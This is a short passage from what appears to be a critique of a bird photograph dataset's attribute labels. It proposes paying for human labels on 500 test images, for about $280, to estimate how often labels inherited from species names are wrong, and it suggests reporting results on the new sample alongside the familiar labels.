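Labeling a small sample of photographs would avoid most of these difficulties. Three answers for each of the 112 attributes on 500 test photographs would cost about $280 at the 2016 rate. That would be enough to estimate how often the species labels are wrong about the bird in the picture. The graded human answers that Collins and colleagues collected already cover some of the test photographs. Researchers could keep using the familiar labels for comparison with earlier work and also report results on the new sample.
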